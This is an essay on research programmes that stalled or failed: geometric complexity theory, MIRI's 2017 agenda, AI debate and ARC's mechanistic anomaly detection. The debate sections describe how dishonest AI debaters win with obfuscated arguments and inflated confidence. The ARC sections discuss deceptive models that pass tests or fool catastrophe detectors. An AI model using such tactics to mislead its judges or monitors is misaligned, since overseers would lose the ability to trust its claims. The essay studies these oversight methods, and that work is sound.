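A proof by someone working within a programme can also rule out one approach while leaving the goal open. The permanent, the subject of Nisan's interactive proof, differs from the determinant only in its signs. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A fast method is known only for the determinant. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that writing the permanent of an m × m matrix as the determinant of an n × n matrix requires n to grow faster than any power of m. For m = 2, changing the sign of b is enough. For m = 20, the general bounds known for decades put the smallest possible n between 200 and about a million.

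Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed *geometric complexity theory* in 2001 to prove a stronger form of the conjecture. They considered the set of polynomials obtained from the n × n determinant by linear changes of variables, along with the limits of such polynomials. The permanent has a lower degree than the determinant, so they padded it by multiplying it by a power of one variable. The functions on the determinant's set, and on the corresponding set for the padded permanent, break up into basic types according to their symmetries. If the padded permanent belongs to the determinant's set, every type must occur at least as many times for the determinant as for the padded permanent.

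The problem is like spelling a word from a box of letter tiles, where each letter stands for a type. The word can't be spelled if the box lacks one of its letters or has too few copies of one. Mulmuley and Sohoni called a missing type an *occurrence obstruction* and conjectured that such obstructions exist. A type with too few copies is a *multiplicity obstruction*. Most of the research went into finding occurrence obstructions, which are simpler.

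*Geometric Complexity Theory* (2013), an introduction for geometers, still expressed optimism about multiplicity obstructions "or even occurrence obstructions", because symmetry essentially determines the sets in question. By then, some papers had ruled out ways of finding occurrence obstructions by looking at types in the limit of large sizes. Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova later ruled out the specific test that Mulmuley and Sohoni had suggested.

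*No occurrence obstructions in geometric complexity theory* (Bürgisser, Ikenmeyer and Panova, 2016) then refuted the conjecture. It proved that when n is at least m²⁵, every type that occurs for the padded permanent also occurs for the determinant. The proof uses almost nothing about either polynomial. Padding restricts the permanent to types of a particular shape, and the determinant's set contains enough padded sums of powers to supply them all. The same would hold for any other polynomial of degree m in m² variables. The result closed off the field's main approach, and it came from inside the field, growing out of a 2014 research programme that Mulmuley and Bürgisser had helped to organise.

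Multiplicity obstructions had not been ruled out. *On geometric complexity theory* (2019) describes a setting in which they separate two sets that occurrence obstructions cannot. Meanwhile, the best lower bound on n stayed at about m²/2 for two decades. *Conormal Lower Bounds for Determinantal Complexity* (2026) reports that a September 2026 preprint raised it to the order of m³ by counting the solutions of systems of equations.

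Two months later, AI settled the matter by other means. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which implies Valiant's conjecture about determinants. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains Anthropic's result, which is that any circuit of additions and multiplications for the n × n permanent has size at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. This bound grows faster than any power of n, but much more slowly than the best known upper bound of about 2ⁿ.

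The main goal of geometric complexity theory, according to *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026), was to show that small circuits cannot even approximate every polynomial in VNP. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) proves a lower bound that also covers approximation. The proof splits a small circuit into simple pieces and bounds how much they can produce by using distances between points rather than comparing multiplicities.

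Mulmuley and Sohoni were right about the goal, but a different method reached it first. Confidence that a statement was true was a reason to work on it, but much weaker evidence that any one method would prove it. The programme still produced useful work. *Recent Advances in Debordering Methods* (2025) lists connections with invariant theory, optimisation and the study of why lower bounds are hard to prove. *Geometric Complexity Theory and Graph Isomorphism* (2026) applies the same ideas to a new question and finds infinitely many pairs of networks that multiplicity obstructions can tell apart but occurrence obstructions cannot.

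### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2017 agenda

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since the early 2000s, gave up an agenda without any published attack or theorem against it. MIRI (2017) announced that it was starting new research alongside its older mathematical work on reasoning and decision-making. Its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), said in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that the main aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent designed from the start to be transparent and possible to align. MIRI doubted that anyone could align a system built on principles like those of current AI, because such a system would be too opaque. Its researchers also wrote software to test their ideas on specific alignment problems.

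Soares acknowledged that many attempts of this kind were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed", but thought that MIRI's had a chance. He wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually give them a way to work on every basic alignment problem. His evidence was that each line of inquiry kept leading to others, and that seemingly unrelated ideas turned out to be connected. He measured progress by "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For the time being, he said, people had to judge this progress mostly from abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations.

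MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private by default. Soares worried that some insights might help others build dangerous AI, and reported that researchers thought more freely when they didn't expect to publish. He acknowledged that MIRI would get less outside scientific feedback and that donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. The policy therefore kept results from some of the people most likely to notice a problem, at a time when the researchers' main evidence was their own sense of progress.

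At the end of 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether the cause was how they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the theory.

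Researchers at MIRI also thought they were moving too slowly. Soares argued that alignment researchers need results before anyone builds a very powerful AI, so a group making slow enough progress is "better off giving up" and trying something else. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. A few staff kept trying to rescue the work, while others left or moved to different experiments. MIRI noted that the rescue attempts took time away from looking for a better plan.

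MIRI spent the next two years looking for one. According to its later strategy update (MIRI, 2024), it then put policy and public communication ahead of research in 2023. Its leaders had lost more of their hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had taken warnings about AI more seriously than the leaders expected. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence (outlined in MIRI's *Summary*, 2026).

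Other researchers can study every broken knapsack cryptosystem and find out why it failed, but they can learn much less from MIRI's project because most of the technical work is private and its leaders could not identify why it failed. MIRI's 2018 update mentions one by-product, a solution to the original version of a problem about how an AI could trust the successors it builds.

MIRI's decision to stop still looks reasonable given its stated reasons. It only had to show that the work was unlikely to succeed in the time available, not that the theory was wrong. A mathematician with the same evidence and no deadline could sensibly have continued.

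## AI debate and arguments whose flaw cannot be found

Unlike MIRI's leaders, researchers on AI debate have known since 2020 that their method fails against arguments whose flaw cannot be found, and several have kept working on it.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training two AI models to argue for opposite answers to a question in front of a human judge, with a reward for the winner. The judge may be unable to answer the question alone. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that honest debaters usually win and training favours honesty.

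*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a company's software. A second model claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing through it, and the second objects to a step that calls a library. They end up disagreeing over which version of the library the company runs, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

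### What perfect debaters could prove

The proposal came with a theorem about PSPACE, the problems solvable with polynomial memory. A judge with polynomial time can settle any of them by watching one debate, provided that the honest debater plays perfectly. Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of 100 moves, with two options at each move. There are about 10³⁰ ways the game could go, far too many for a judge to search. But the judge can have the debaters play the game and see who wins. If the first player can force a win, a perfect debater on that side will do so. The same method works for every problem in PSPACE because each one can be efficiently rewritten as a game like this.

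Such a judge also needs to read very little, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time*. One debater writes down the value of every gate in a circuit that computes the answer. The other points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks that gate. If the circuit has s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate to check, and three more for its value and its two inputs. For a billion gates, that is about 33 bits.

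Human time doesn't limit debate between perfect debaters, but the second debater has to know which gate is wrong. In experiments with people, the honest debater often didn't know.

### Experiments with human debaters

Irving hired Beth Barnes to test debate with people. The debaters argued about physics problems involving an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, before judges who did not know the answers. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes several ways dishonest debaters won at first and the rules that stopped them.

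Some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Under a new rule, the opponent could question a copy of the debater that didn't know which part of the argument was under attack. With human debaters, someone has to play the copy. A dishonest debater then had to commit to one meaning or risk a contradiction. In theory, this rule lets perfect debaters settle a larger class of problems than PSPACE. Debaters could also gain an advantage by overstating their confidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the liar says 99.99%, a judge who rewards whoever was closer to the outcome will prefer the liar 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored probabilities with a rule that makes honest estimates the best strategy.

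"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" (2020) reported an unsolved problem with debate. A dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know the argument is wrong because they know its conclusion is false, but neither can find the mistake.

Their simplest example is a debate over whether RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number made by multiplying two undisclosed primes, has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a fast test that shows the number is not prime, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always identify the false one could also factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest debater's proof must contain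 a mistake somewhere.

Suppose each debater's argument has 10,000 steps, and the dishonest debater's argument has a single false step. A judge who checks 100 random steps of each argument has a 1% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge finds no mistake in either argument, while each debater insists that the other's contains one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA example would fool a good judge, who might see that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, a debater chooses a subclaim that an honest person might make. It should probably be true if the debater's answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports it with more subclaims of the same kind. If the answer is wrong, the debater eventually has a collection of substantial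 false claims that make it easy to defend.

Honest arguments could also be long and fragile. The researchers wrote out two, which had 20 to 30 claims each and were still far from complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side.

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might take too much computation. The experiments showed that ordinary people could deliberately and frequently create situations where it did. Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hope had been "overly optimistic", and that a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that someone could verify with the debater's own computing resources. In complexity terms, if the debaters can solve only problems in P, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, where a prover sends one proof and an efficient verifier checks it using random numbers.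 Theorists believe MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

The 2018 theorem is still true, since it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The counterexample weakened the case that its result applies to debaters that somebody could train.

### Writing the whole argument out

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the first reply, doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates it with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She writes instructions for reviewing the literature, and some of them need human judgement, such as leaving out studies with clear flaws. The debate then has three steps:

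1. One debater follows the instructions and writes down every step, including predictions of what a person would judge.
2. The other debater points to a step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, which takes at most one human judgement.

If the instructions take T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of computing, even when its opponent uses vastly more. Obfuscation doesn't work because every step is simple enough for a person to judge and the honest debater has enough computing to check them all.

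Doubly-efficient debate requires somebody to write out the full argument in steps a person can judge. Suppose a model reaches its answer in 1,000 steps, each of which takes 1,000 human-sized steps to justify. The full argument has a million steps. A recursive debate would need only 2,000, because the first debater would write out its own 1,000 steps and then expand the one that its opponent challenged. But if one of the original 1,000 is false and neither debater knows which, the opponent has to check the expansion of each, which brings back the million. So doubly-efficient debate, like Euler's formula limited to convex solids, is correct but leaves out the cases for which people most wanted debate.

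*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also describes an attempt to rescue recursion. In the RSA example, the honest debater could multiply two primes it chose itself and ask a fresh copy of its opponent whether the product has factors. If the copy says no, as the opponent did, the honest debater can prove that the copy lied.

This requires a way to make up problems with known answers that look just like the real ones, which is not always possible. For example, if the task is to find an input for which a cryptographic hash function gives a particular fixed output, making up an instance with a known answer is as hard as solving one. It is easy if the person setting the problem can choose the output, because they can pick an input and hash it. A commenter added that the copy could say "I don't know". The reply was that the honest debater would need to show that the two problems were similarly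 difficult, and that nobody knew how to make this precise. The researchers were by then working on a different protocol.

### Estimating instead of refuting

That protocol was prover-estimator debate. Because an honest debater may be unable to find the false step, the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer requires it to:

1. Alice, the prover, states an answer and breaks it into subclaims.
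2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains whenever she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error. In the early rounds, the error is any inconsistency between his probability for a claim and his probabilities for its parts. In the last round, it is the difference between his probability and the person's verdict.

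Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob never finds the false subclaim.

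Now suppose that all ten subclaims are true and Bob wrongly insists that one is false. Alice gains 0.1 each time, or only 0.01 with a hundred subclaims. Bob can deny a true conclusion and lose very little by spreading his doubt over many parts. To prevent this, the protocol accepts only arguments that are *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. An argument from a two-thirds majority of many studies has a ρ of about 4, however many studies there are.

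Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove two guarantees for a debate with d levels:

- An honest prover that has a stable argument, and can answer every question in it, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For every prover there is an estimator, using computation not too much greater than the prover's, that limits the prover's average reward to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions it answers correctly. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

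The second guarantee deals with the liar, at least in the model, but "not too much greater" can allow a large increase, because the bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It builds one by gradually correcting Bob's probabilities against the true answers, which nobody training a real debater would have.

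The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using the conditional probability of each subclaim given the ones before it. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are co-authors of the July 2026 revision, found the error and fixed it with the definition above, which uses each subclaim's probability on its own. As with the theorem about natural latents, one definition was wrong, but the idea behind the proof still worked.

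### Barnes's objection

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum, and Barnes replied in the comments. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should substantially change views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for such methods. She also thought the paper's title was a little misleading and that the protocol did not solve the examples in her original post.

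Her reason was that she had always seen the problem as how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Preventing liars from winning is easy if the judge may reject every argument that could be obfuscated. Prover-estimator debate rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are honest. In the RSA example, it would reject the claim that no interval contains a factor, but it would also reject an honest proof about the primality test if the proof depended on every step being correct.

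Jacob Pfau, who works on debate at the UK AI Security Institute, asked whether Barnes had already known that only honest debaters faced a problem, since the result should be new to many other people. I think both have a point, but Barnes's matters more for the agenda's goal, which was to learn whatever information a model has.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models with access to the same heuristics. He expects Alice to find arguments that Bob can't answer if she is stronger or if Bob can't see what she is thinking.

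### A price for sensitive arguments

The three researchers who repaired the theorem also published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In this protocol, Alice breaks her answer into subclaims and states whether each is true. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too much on a few of them, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, and they continue with that one.

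Their example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds do. If most don't, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she cited, so checking one of her cited papers at random has at least a 1/4 chance of exposing her. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers do, a single wrongly counted paper could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to rule that out.

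The same calculation works for other majorities. The last column assumes a debate with five levels and a vote of the same kind at each:

| Papers Alice cites, out of 99 | Fewest that must be false if she is wrong | Chance that one random pick is false | Chance of exposing her after five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 1 in 30 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 1 in 880 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 1 in 312 million |

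For arguments that aren't simple votes, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of mistakes big enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the *fractional block sensitivity*, which equals the stability number ρ. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. If Bob picks subclaims with probability proportional to their weights, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a mistaken one at each level, and at least a 1/ρ^d chance of following mistakes through all d levels to something a person can judge.

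Repeating the debate a modest multiple of ρ^d times therefore almost certainly exposes a false answer. With 66 of 99 at each of five levels, this takes a few thousand debates, while the full argument has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom.

The new protocol covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantees are better because they hold for each question rather than on average over many. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob no longer needs to tailor his strategy to Alice's. He only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, and doesn't have to know which of them are false.

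Li and colleagues also prove that nobody can do much better without a new kind of information. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker that sees the whole tree of subclaims and can consult human judgement only by asking questions. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step and all the questions at the bottom are different, a checker that is right 90% of the time must ask at least 0.8ρ^d questions. That is about 700 questions in the 66-paper case and 250 million in the 50-paper case.

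The proof resembles the missing-string argument from 1988. If a checker can ask only a few questions, there must be some set of answers that it mostly ignores and that would reverse the conclusion if changed. The checker will usually miss such a change. The bound applies to each particular argument, so assuming that real questions are easier than the worst case doesn't avoid it.

The theorem's conditions leave a debate researcher three options. The first is to find a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion. The second is to use Bob's own knowledge. The theorem assumes a checker with no knowledge of its own, but a real Bob could solve many of the same problems as Alice. The third is to learn something about human judgement besides the answers people give.

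### Human judgement as an oracle

The third option would resemble the workaround that led to IP = PSPACE, but Irving and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have argued that it is probably unavailable. People can answer questions, but nobody has a formula for how they do it, so a proof has to treat them as an oracle. A result about interactive proofs is therefore useful for alignment only if it relativises.

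The sum-check protocol fails this test because the verifier has to evaluate a formula at inputs that are neither true nor false. A person can say whether a study has a clear flaw, but there is no answer to what they would say if "the study has a clear flaw" had the value 10 instead of true or false.

Debate meets the requirement that a method work with any oracle, because the judge only asks the oracle ordinary questions. In the 100-move game, the debaters can still play and the judge can still ask a person who won. Adding a second, competing prover lets the judge decide every PSPACE problem again, whatever the oracle. Irving's group calls the requirement a heuristic and accepts that someone may find an exception. Li and colleagues also think it implausible that the algebraic methods will work for human judgement, since that would essentially mean reading the code that implements it.

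In July 2026, three cryptographers tested the limits of this reasoning in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026). They wanted to do without the second debater because debate needs two equally capable models, one of which is honest. They cite a 2025 proof by other researchers that no single-prover protocol relativises for every computation, but they found two restricted cases in which one prover is enough.

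In the first case, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If ε is 1%, a prover can only produce a false result by falsifying more than 1% of the answers, and 300 random checks would catch at least one of these about 95% of the time. The prover must settle its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check, which is hard to enforce, especially when later questions depend on earlier answers. The protocol enforces this partly by making the prover send short checksums in advance.

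In the second case, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and the verifier needs only one query. A database can be put into this form because someone can list its contents, which nobody can do for a person's answers to every possible question. Chen and her co-authors see the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. If some kinds of human judgement can be learned this way, the algebraic workaround would become available again for them.

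The requirement to relativise has survived this test, since the first protocol satisfies it and the second depends on a special kind of oracle. But a second debater is not always necessary. Researchers who set out to avoid debate also needed almost the same condition as those who were improving it. Li and colleagues show that a computation robust to a fraction ε of wrong answers has sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. This similarity makes me more confident that sensitivity is a real obstacle and not a side effect of one protocol's design.

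### Models that have to learn, and judges who make mistakes

Most of this theory describes how ideal debaters would play, but models have to learn to play. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn from a series of verdicts which arguments convince the judge. In some cases, debaters who compete never learn the right answers, whereas debaters who cooperate to get information from the judge learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

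Wrong verdicts can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. In ordinary learning of this kind, k wrong labels lead to about k extra mistakes, plus a smaller term. Lechner and her co-authors construct debate problems in which k wrong verdicts force mistakes in proportion to dk, where d is the number of mistakes the debaters would make with a perfect judge. With d = 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could lead to roughly a thousand mistakes. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how typical they are.

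Stability doesn't necessarily protect against a judge who is wrong in a consistent direction. One commenter on the prover-estimator post imagined people who always find pleasant claims more probable. Alice could exploit this bias when she chooses the subclaims. Irving agreed that this was a big issue and gave the example of automated safety research, where people love to be optimistic that a new scheme will work.

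### Do important questions have stable arguments?

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano wrote that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it had many flaws. Later work has formalized this idea in theorems and quantified "robust enough". It has also answered half of the original problem, because within the model an obfuscated argument no longer wins. Whether honest debaters can win on important questions depends on how often those questions have stable arguments, and there is no theorem about that.

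A proof reported by Brown-Cohen and Irving gives some reason for hope. It shows that a claim has a stable argument whenever enough independent evidence supports the basic facts underneath it. The construction takes majority votes, much as engineers build reliable computers from unreliable parts. But a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. Ten studies that used the same faulty instrument, for example, are not ten independent pieces of evidence. The proof also requires Alice to know the answers to the subclaims. Otherwise, Irving notes, one could turn any problem into polynomials and get plenty of supporting evidence that no debater could evaluate.

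Barnes thought it was fairly easy to find examples of knowledge that no short, stable argument supports. She cited Christiano's example of a model that has learned to translate a language without any translated texts. The model may be right about what a sentence means because of patterns across millions of other sentences, even if no short argument can show this. She also acknowledged that such examples might be rare, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have won with more independent lines of evidence.

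The 2025 paper suggests that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain observations. This would handle the RSA example. It helps less with an argument that a complicated plan is safe, because the plan's safety may depend on a hundred separate things going right, none of which anyone can prove formally.

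Experiments could show how common such arguments are. Irving thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes wants experiments to use well-trained judges and test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, because a small but significant improvement over some baseline would be little evidence about this problem. Pfau has suggested a debate over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in which only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different, valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue from a sense of what is natural in a textbook.

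Debate is still part of plans for overseeing advanced AI, although the problem of obfuscated arguments remains unsolved. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out a research agenda for the UK AI Security Institute, lists a "solution to obfuscated arguments" among its required ingredients. Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that "we don't have a good solution to this problem". He added that the problem could affect any method in which AI models help people supervise stronger ones, so switching from debate to another such method might not avoid it.

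## Mechanistic explanations of neural networks and the objections to them

AI debate needs a person to judge at least the last step of an argument. Since publishing the ELK report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has mostly worked towards explanations of neural networks that no person would have to read.

In ELK's vault, the camera may show a diamond because the diamond is there or because someone has tampered with the camera. ARC proposed a method it calls *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which explains why the camera shows a diamond in ordinary cases and raises an alarm when a new plan leads to the same picture for a different reason. The human simulator arose from training a reporter on people's answers, which this method doesn't do.

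The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has described its work on explaining neural networks as combining mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find out how a network computes its answers, with formal verification, which proves properties of programs. ARC expects an explanation to be about as large as the network and just as hard for people to follow, so an algorithm would have to use it.

### Heuristic explanations

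Proofs about everything a large network does are probably unrealistic, so ARC looks for *heuristic explanations*, which may use plausible but unproven assumptions. The main assumption is that two things are independent until someone points out a connection.

One whole number in four is divisible by 4, and one in six is divisible by 6. If these were independent, one number in 24 would be divisible by both. The real figure is one in 12, because both groups contain only even numbers. Half of all numbers are even, and of those, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, which gives ½ × ½ × ⅓ = 1/12. Accounting for the shared factor of 2 corrects the estimate without any counting.

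Mathematicians reason the same way about twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13. Around a million, about one number in 14 is prime, so n and n + 2 should both be prime for about one n in 190. Accounting for links between the two numbers, such as their being both odd or both even, raises the estimate by about a third. The chance falls so slowly as n grows that the pairs should never run out. Mathematicians generally find this argument convincing, although it isn't a proof.

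ARC's agenda depends on a broader idea that the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the *no-coincidence principle*. If a computation does something extremely unlikely according to a heuristic estimate, there should be a reason, and ARC expects someone could write it down at reasonable length. For example, a reversible circuit on ten bits rearranges the 1,024 inputs in one of about 10²⁶⁴⁰ ways. If a random-looking circuit returned every input unchanged, people would look for a reason, such as the second half of the circuit undoing the first.

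The principle is hard to refute, because ARC can answer any unexplained surprise by saying that nobody has found the reason yet. ARC's newer conjecture is easier to test because it limits how much computation an explanation may need.

### Catastrophes too rare to sample

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how ARC would use a mechanistic explanation. Developers build a catastrophe detector, such as a group of AI models that spends a long time investigating whether an action was harmful. They then look for inputs on which the main model sets off the detector, and train the model to do so less often. This requires estimating how often the detector would go off, but random tests may never set it off.

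Suppose the detector goes off only when three independent conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. All three are then true for one input in 10¹⁸. At a million runs a second, testing that many inputs would take about 32,000 years. Someone who knew about the three conditions could test each one separately on a million inputs, which takes three seconds in total, and multiply the three frequencies.

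A million inputs contain only about one case of each condition, and often none, so a reliable estimate requires more inputs. With 100 million inputs for each condition, each estimate is typically off by about 10%, and the tests still take only five minutes.

The hard part is knowing that the conditions are independent. If one hidden trigger causes all three, they occur together once in a million inputs, and multiplying their probabilities understates the danger by a factor of a trillion. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC physicist Mike Winer's own account of the agenda, similarly argues that no single neuron can deceive anyone, so checking neurons one at a time would miss deception that depends on how they interact. An explanation has to divide the network into simple parts that can't interact undetected.

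The plan also assumes that the detector recognises catastrophes. A model more capable than the detector might fool it, and *Competing with sampling* mostly leaves that problem for later.

### The matching sampling principle

A *mechanistic* method estimates a network's behaviour from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs will resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 50 yes-or-no values as input, and a simple analysis of its weights suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would use the 100 known outputs but keep the estimate of 0 for the other roughly 10¹⁵ inputs, which gives an average of almost exactly 0.

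That looks perverse if the network really does always output 1. ARC expects such a network to have a short explanation, and the estimator should change its answer only when it receives that explanation. The caution makes more sense for a model that may behave well only in tests.

ARC's *matching sampling principle* conjectures that caution of this kind need not cost any accuracy. For every type of network, there should be an estimator that meets these conditions:

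- It receives the network's weights, an explanation at most a fixed number of times longer than the weights, and a question about the network's average behaviour.
- It takes about as long as running the network on N random inputs.
- Its squared error, averaged over random questions, is no larger than one would expect from averaging those N outputs.
- It is mechanistic.

The questions have to be random because the explanation could otherwise just contain the answer.

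For example, a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs might output 1 on 49% of input combinations when a simple analysis predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the explanation shows that only the first ten inputs matter, the estimator can run the network on all 1,024 combinations of those ten and get the exact figure.

In some cases the remaining details are effectively random, so ARC claims only that its estimators can do at least as well as sampling. It hopes they will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. That doesn't follow from the claim, which is itself not fully formal because ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic".

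An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it. A second version of the principle therefore adds an algorithm that tracks the network and builds the explanation during training, using about as much computing as the training itself. This would roughly double the computing needed, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

### Facts with no explanation inside the network

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its larger plans. ARC supported him in writing a series of posts in 2025 about the obstacles.

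Matolcsi's greatest worry was about facts that a network picks up from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because "Obama" followed "Barack" in its training text. The network doesn't contain the reasons a man of that name became president, so an explanation has to include the pattern as a brute fact. But then it might also include "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, which would make it useless for detecting deception.

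At the time, ARC planned to score explanations by how well they covered whatever mattered, and let an optimiser allocate its effort. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define such a score. A model might represent that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity causes both. A score that rewarded deeper explanations could make the optimiser use all its effort rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything to do with deception.

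One commenter replied that training already determines which facts a network memorises and which it derives, so the right score might determine this in the same way for explanations. A sceptic answered that training can ignore whatever doesn't improve performance, but an explanation has to cover scheming even when scheming doesn't affect performance.

Matolcsi also asked how an explanation should account for things outside the network. If a model uses a Python interpreter, its success depends partly on the interpreter working. If it hires people, the natural explanation of its success is that they are competent and want to do their job. In the vault example, the same kind of explanation would be that a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond. This is equally true of an AI that guards the diamond honestly and one that tampers with the camera.

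In 2026 ARC replied that it had once been willing to treat some results of computation as brute facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, but now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. Given two chess programs, for instance, an estimator should be able to predict how much losing a queen reduces one program's chance of winning, and its prediction should be more accurate than one made by playing games with the same amount of compute. Only facts about data from the outside world may remain unexplained, and ARC prefers the simplest set of these that accounts for the model's performance. "Barack is followed by Obama" is a simple fact, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model.

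This change answers the worry that ARC could call any inconvenient behaviour a brute fact, at least for a system such as a chess program, whose whole environment is computational. It also makes failure easier to recognise. But ARC has taken on a much larger task, and it acknowledges in its reply that the change moves the difficulty to an earlier stage.

The problem of dividing effort has also changed. ARC now wants one explanation of everything training has built into the network, and leaves unimportant details to the estimator's running time. It still has to choose which facts about the world to include. It plans to represent the internet, tools and people with learned models, but has done little work on this. Another ARC researcher had hoped to leave out facts about the world, but came to agree with Matolcsi that no realistic use of the method could avoid them, because any model worth worrying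 about learns from real data.

Winer argues that we can learn about the world from samples because nobody has optimised nature to look good to people, whereas training has optimised the model to do so. This argument is reasonable for measuring how often users ask for help with homework, but less reassuring when the data includes text from other AI systems or from people trying to manipulate the model.

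### Vaintrob's objection and partial retraction

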